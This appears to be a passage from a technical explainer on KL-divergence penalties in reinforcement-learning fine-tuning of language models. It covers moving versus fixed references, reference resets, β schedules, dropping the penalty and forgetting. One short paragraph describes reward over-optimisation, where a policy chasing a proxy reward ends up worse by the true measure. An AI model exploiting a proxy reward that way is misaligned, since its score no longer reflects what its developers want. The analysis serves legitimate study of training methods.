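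The mirror-descent study tested drift penalties together with entropy-like bonuses in more than 500,000 training runs on four small environments. Some regularisation was always necessary, but an entropy bonus and a KL drift penalty could partly replace each other. When one was weak, performance depended mainly on the other. However, a short calculation shows that replacing one with the other can change the final policy, even if training remains stable.

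### Repeated updates add up

Suppose the reward is fixed, and each update finds the exact optimum with a penalty of β for diverging from the latest policy. Writing ∝ for "proportional to", we get

π_1 ∝ π_ref exp(r/β)

π_2 ∝ π_1 exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref exp(2r/β)

and, after k updates, π_k ∝ π_ref exp(kr/β). This is the Gibbs policy for the original reference at temperature β/k. So k updates at β, each starting from the last result, are equivalent to one update at β/k. Moving the reference limits how fast the policy changes, not how far it eventually goes.

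Here are four updates at β = 1 in the three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Updates | A | B | C | KL from the previous policy | KL from the original reference | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | | 0 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.859 | 0.11 | 1.69 | 0.33 |
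| 4 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 0.04 | 2.02 | 0.25 |

The second update gives exactly the policy we found earlier for β = 0.5. The two steps have divergences of 0.30 and 0.24 nats, each measured from the policy before it, but the final policy is 1.06 nats from the original reference, about twice their sum. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so many small steps in one direction produce a total divergence much larger than the sum of their individual divergences. The divergences of a hundred updates at β = 100 sum to about 0.003 nats, but the final policy is 0.30 nats from the original reference.

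If the temperature changes between updates, the inverse temperatures add. A KL limit on each update therefore also moves the policy along the Gibbs curve, with a different β at each step. Zhao, Ma and colleagues prove a stronger version for two stages. Let η = η₁ + η₂, and let π_1 be the Gibbs policy after a first stage at inverse temperature η₁, with log-partition log Z₁. Then, for every policy π,

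η E_π[r] − KL(π‖π_ref) = log Z₁ + η₂ E_π[r] − KL(π‖π_1).

The two objectives differ only by a constant, so they rank all policies identically, including those that a limited network can represent. This identity requires the same reward in both stages, but GIFT's fine-tuning stage rewards matching an example token and its later stage rewards a correct final answer. The identity therefore motivates the method but does not prove it optimal.

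Keeping both penalties changes the result. If the policy starts at π_ref and the reward is fixed, every update in the mirror-descent scheme gives a Gibbs policy, whose inverse temperature follows

η_{k+1} = (1 + λη_k)/(β + λ).

With β = λ = 1, the inverse temperature goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and approaches 1. For any β > 0, it settles at 1/β, where β is the weight on the fixed reference. The weight on the moving reference, λ, affects only how quickly it gets there. With β = 0, the inverse temperature rises by 1/λ at every update and never settles.

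This matters most when the reward is a proxy. In the earlier over-optimisation example, where C is really worth 0, the gold reward is highest after one update. After two updates, the policy is worse than the original reference, although neither update moved it by more than 0.3 nats.

### Resetting the reference, or lowering β

A middle option between fixing the reference and moving it at every update is to replace it occasionally. In *Scaling Up RL*, an NVIDIA report, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) did this while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO and β = 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they copied the current policy into the reference and restarted the optimiser, because they had found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss and shrink the useful updates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the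 same reason for the resets in ProRL, a related method, and says that standard training stalls after a few hundred steps.

At β = 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats subtracts only 0.01 from the reward, so it is surprising that the penalty could dominate. The NVIDIA team's estimator, k3, may explain it. When k3 is in the loss, the penalty pushes up the probability of a sampled token with weight β(π_ref/π − 1). If the token has become 10,000 times less likely than under the reference, that weight is about 1, as large as a typical reward signal in GRPO. A few such tokens could cause the sudden jumps in KL that the team saw. Resetting the reference policy removes these large weights by making every ratio 1.

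The clearest evidence comes from the first stage. When the team extended it without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After they reset the reference policy and kept the other settings unchanged, validation scores continued to rise. But they also restarted the optimiser at the same time, and no run tested that change alone. Later stages also added new data, penalised responses that did not end properly and changed the number of samples per prompt. The final gains of 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 in logic puzzles therefore cannot be attributed to the resets alone. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format.

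Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, instead kept the original reference and loosened the penalty by lowering β during training. Their method fits the Gibbs formula by least squares, like the regression methods described earlier. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they lowered β from 0.012 to 0.004 over the first half of training. By the repeated-update identity, the final target is the same as after three exact updates at β = 0.012 with a moving reference.

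A lower final β tended to improve accuracy, but training became unstable at around 0.003. For models trained to summarise Reddit posts, β fell from 1 to 0.05. A slower decline gave a lower divergence and a lower win rate for the largest model, as expected from the frontier between reward and divergence. The GSM8K comparisons used only two runs per setting, so they are better evidence of a trade-off than of the best value of β.

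Resetting the reference and lowering β have the same target only if optimisation is exact. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the original reference, but training has accidentally made one a thousand times as likely as the other. With the original reference, the penalty still pushes the two probabilities back towards equality, even if weakly. After a reset, the new optimum keeps the thousand-to-one ratio. A reset therefore makes both the progress and the accidental changes from earlier training permanent.

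### Dropping the penalty when answers can be checked

When a checker supplies the reward, there is no learned reward model to mislead, and DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two influential 2025 variants of GRPO, both drop the KL term. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the argument that the term keeps a model too close to the reference and so limits its reasoning. Liu, Diao and colleagues describe a related argument, that a model naturally diverges from the reference as it learns to reason at length. Dropping the term also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

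Lu and colleagues trained three small models on 8,523 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly at each method's best checkpoint. Their own method, PrAg-PO, varies the instructions and answer format during training.

| Starting model | GRPO, β = 0.001 | DAPO, no penalty | PrAg-PO, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
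| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.5 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

A model can do well without a KL penalty, but the table does not isolate the penalty's effect because DAPO also changes the clipping limits. The table also reports only the best checkpoints, so it omits what happened afterwards. Runs without a penalty often collapsed after 400 to 1,500 steps, and even PrAg-PO can collapse if trained for long enough.

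Lu and colleagues then raised β to 0.04 in GRPO. The stronger penalty delayed the collapse, but accuracy was much lower than with PrAg-PO. Huang, Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in the experiments described in the previous section.

Whether the penalty is worth keeping may depend on the model it protects. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied a one-layer transformer that learns to find paths through a network of 100 points. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, training with a KL penalty can settle only where each possible next step either has zero probability or has a probability proportional to

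π_ref(step) exp( P(step)/β ),

where P(step) is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path under the trained policy. A good step that the base model makes rarely keeps some probability, but it cannot easily become common.

When Wang and colleagues trained a model without a penalty, it reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training problems but ended up giving only one path for each. Its accuracy on new problems then fell as training continued. With a penalty, the model kept several paths, but its training accuracy was lower and its possible gains on new problems were smaller. They conclude that the penalty helps a capable base model and hinders a weak one, which could explain why published results disagree. However, all their runs started from the same base model, so this conclusion relies on the theorem, not on a direct comparison of strong and weak base models.

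The NVIDIA team similarly argues that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to models that have not yet had supervised fine-tuning, while its own model could already reason coherently. In its tests, GRPO without a penalty quickly lost entropy, and a penalty of 0.0001 slowed the decline. But in Lu and colleagues' experiments, DAPO slightly outperformed GRPO even when training started from the same fine-tuned model that NVIDIA used. The two teams used different training data and different values of β, so these results don't settle the disagreement.

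Research recipes from 2026 differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. Lu and colleagues call dropping it "common practice", but the survey reports that most papers keep a KL term. It adds that methods without any regularisation rely on clipping, careful prompt selection and reward normalisation for stability. For agents that browse the web, *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) keeps a reference policy and trains towards the Gibbs policy for estimated advantages. Zhang's KLPO uses a moving reference.

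### Does staying close prevent forgetting?

Even with a checker, training still needs to preserve abilities that the reward leaves out. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up objects. They then tested abilities the training had not covered, such as the language model's common-sense reasoning and programming. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the older abilities much better.

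Across many training settings, the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_0‖π), averaged over prompts from the *new* task, where π_0 is the model before training and π is the model after it. A developer can therefore measure this divergence without knowing which old abilities are at risk. For the language models, a quadratic function of the divergence fitted forgetting with an R² of 0.71.

The fit was closer, at 0.96, in a small experiment where a network learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many policies were perfectly accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which of these was closest to the original network. Supervised training on labels from that policy caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised training on data from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched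 that model's balance of learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that the final policy matters more than the algorithm that produces it.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its training data. The model learns from responses it already gives fairly often, so among the many good solutions it tends to find one near the starting point, though this may not be the nearest. In the previous section's example of two correct answers and one wrong one, following the gradient of expected reward to 99.9 per cent success gives a reverse KL of 0.97 nats from the start, while the Gibbs policy with the same success rate has a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats.

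*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting and smaller divergences with GRPO than with supervised fine-tuning, but it found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. The correlation between KL divergence and lost performance was 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The paper estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which would weaken any correlation.

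None of this evidence directly tests the KL penalty, because the reinforcement learning runs in "RL's Razor" had no explicit penalty, and the divergence that predicted forgetting was the forward KL, whereas the usual penalty is the reverse KL. The InstructGPT experiments described earlier did test the penalty, and making it stronger did not reverse the performance losses.
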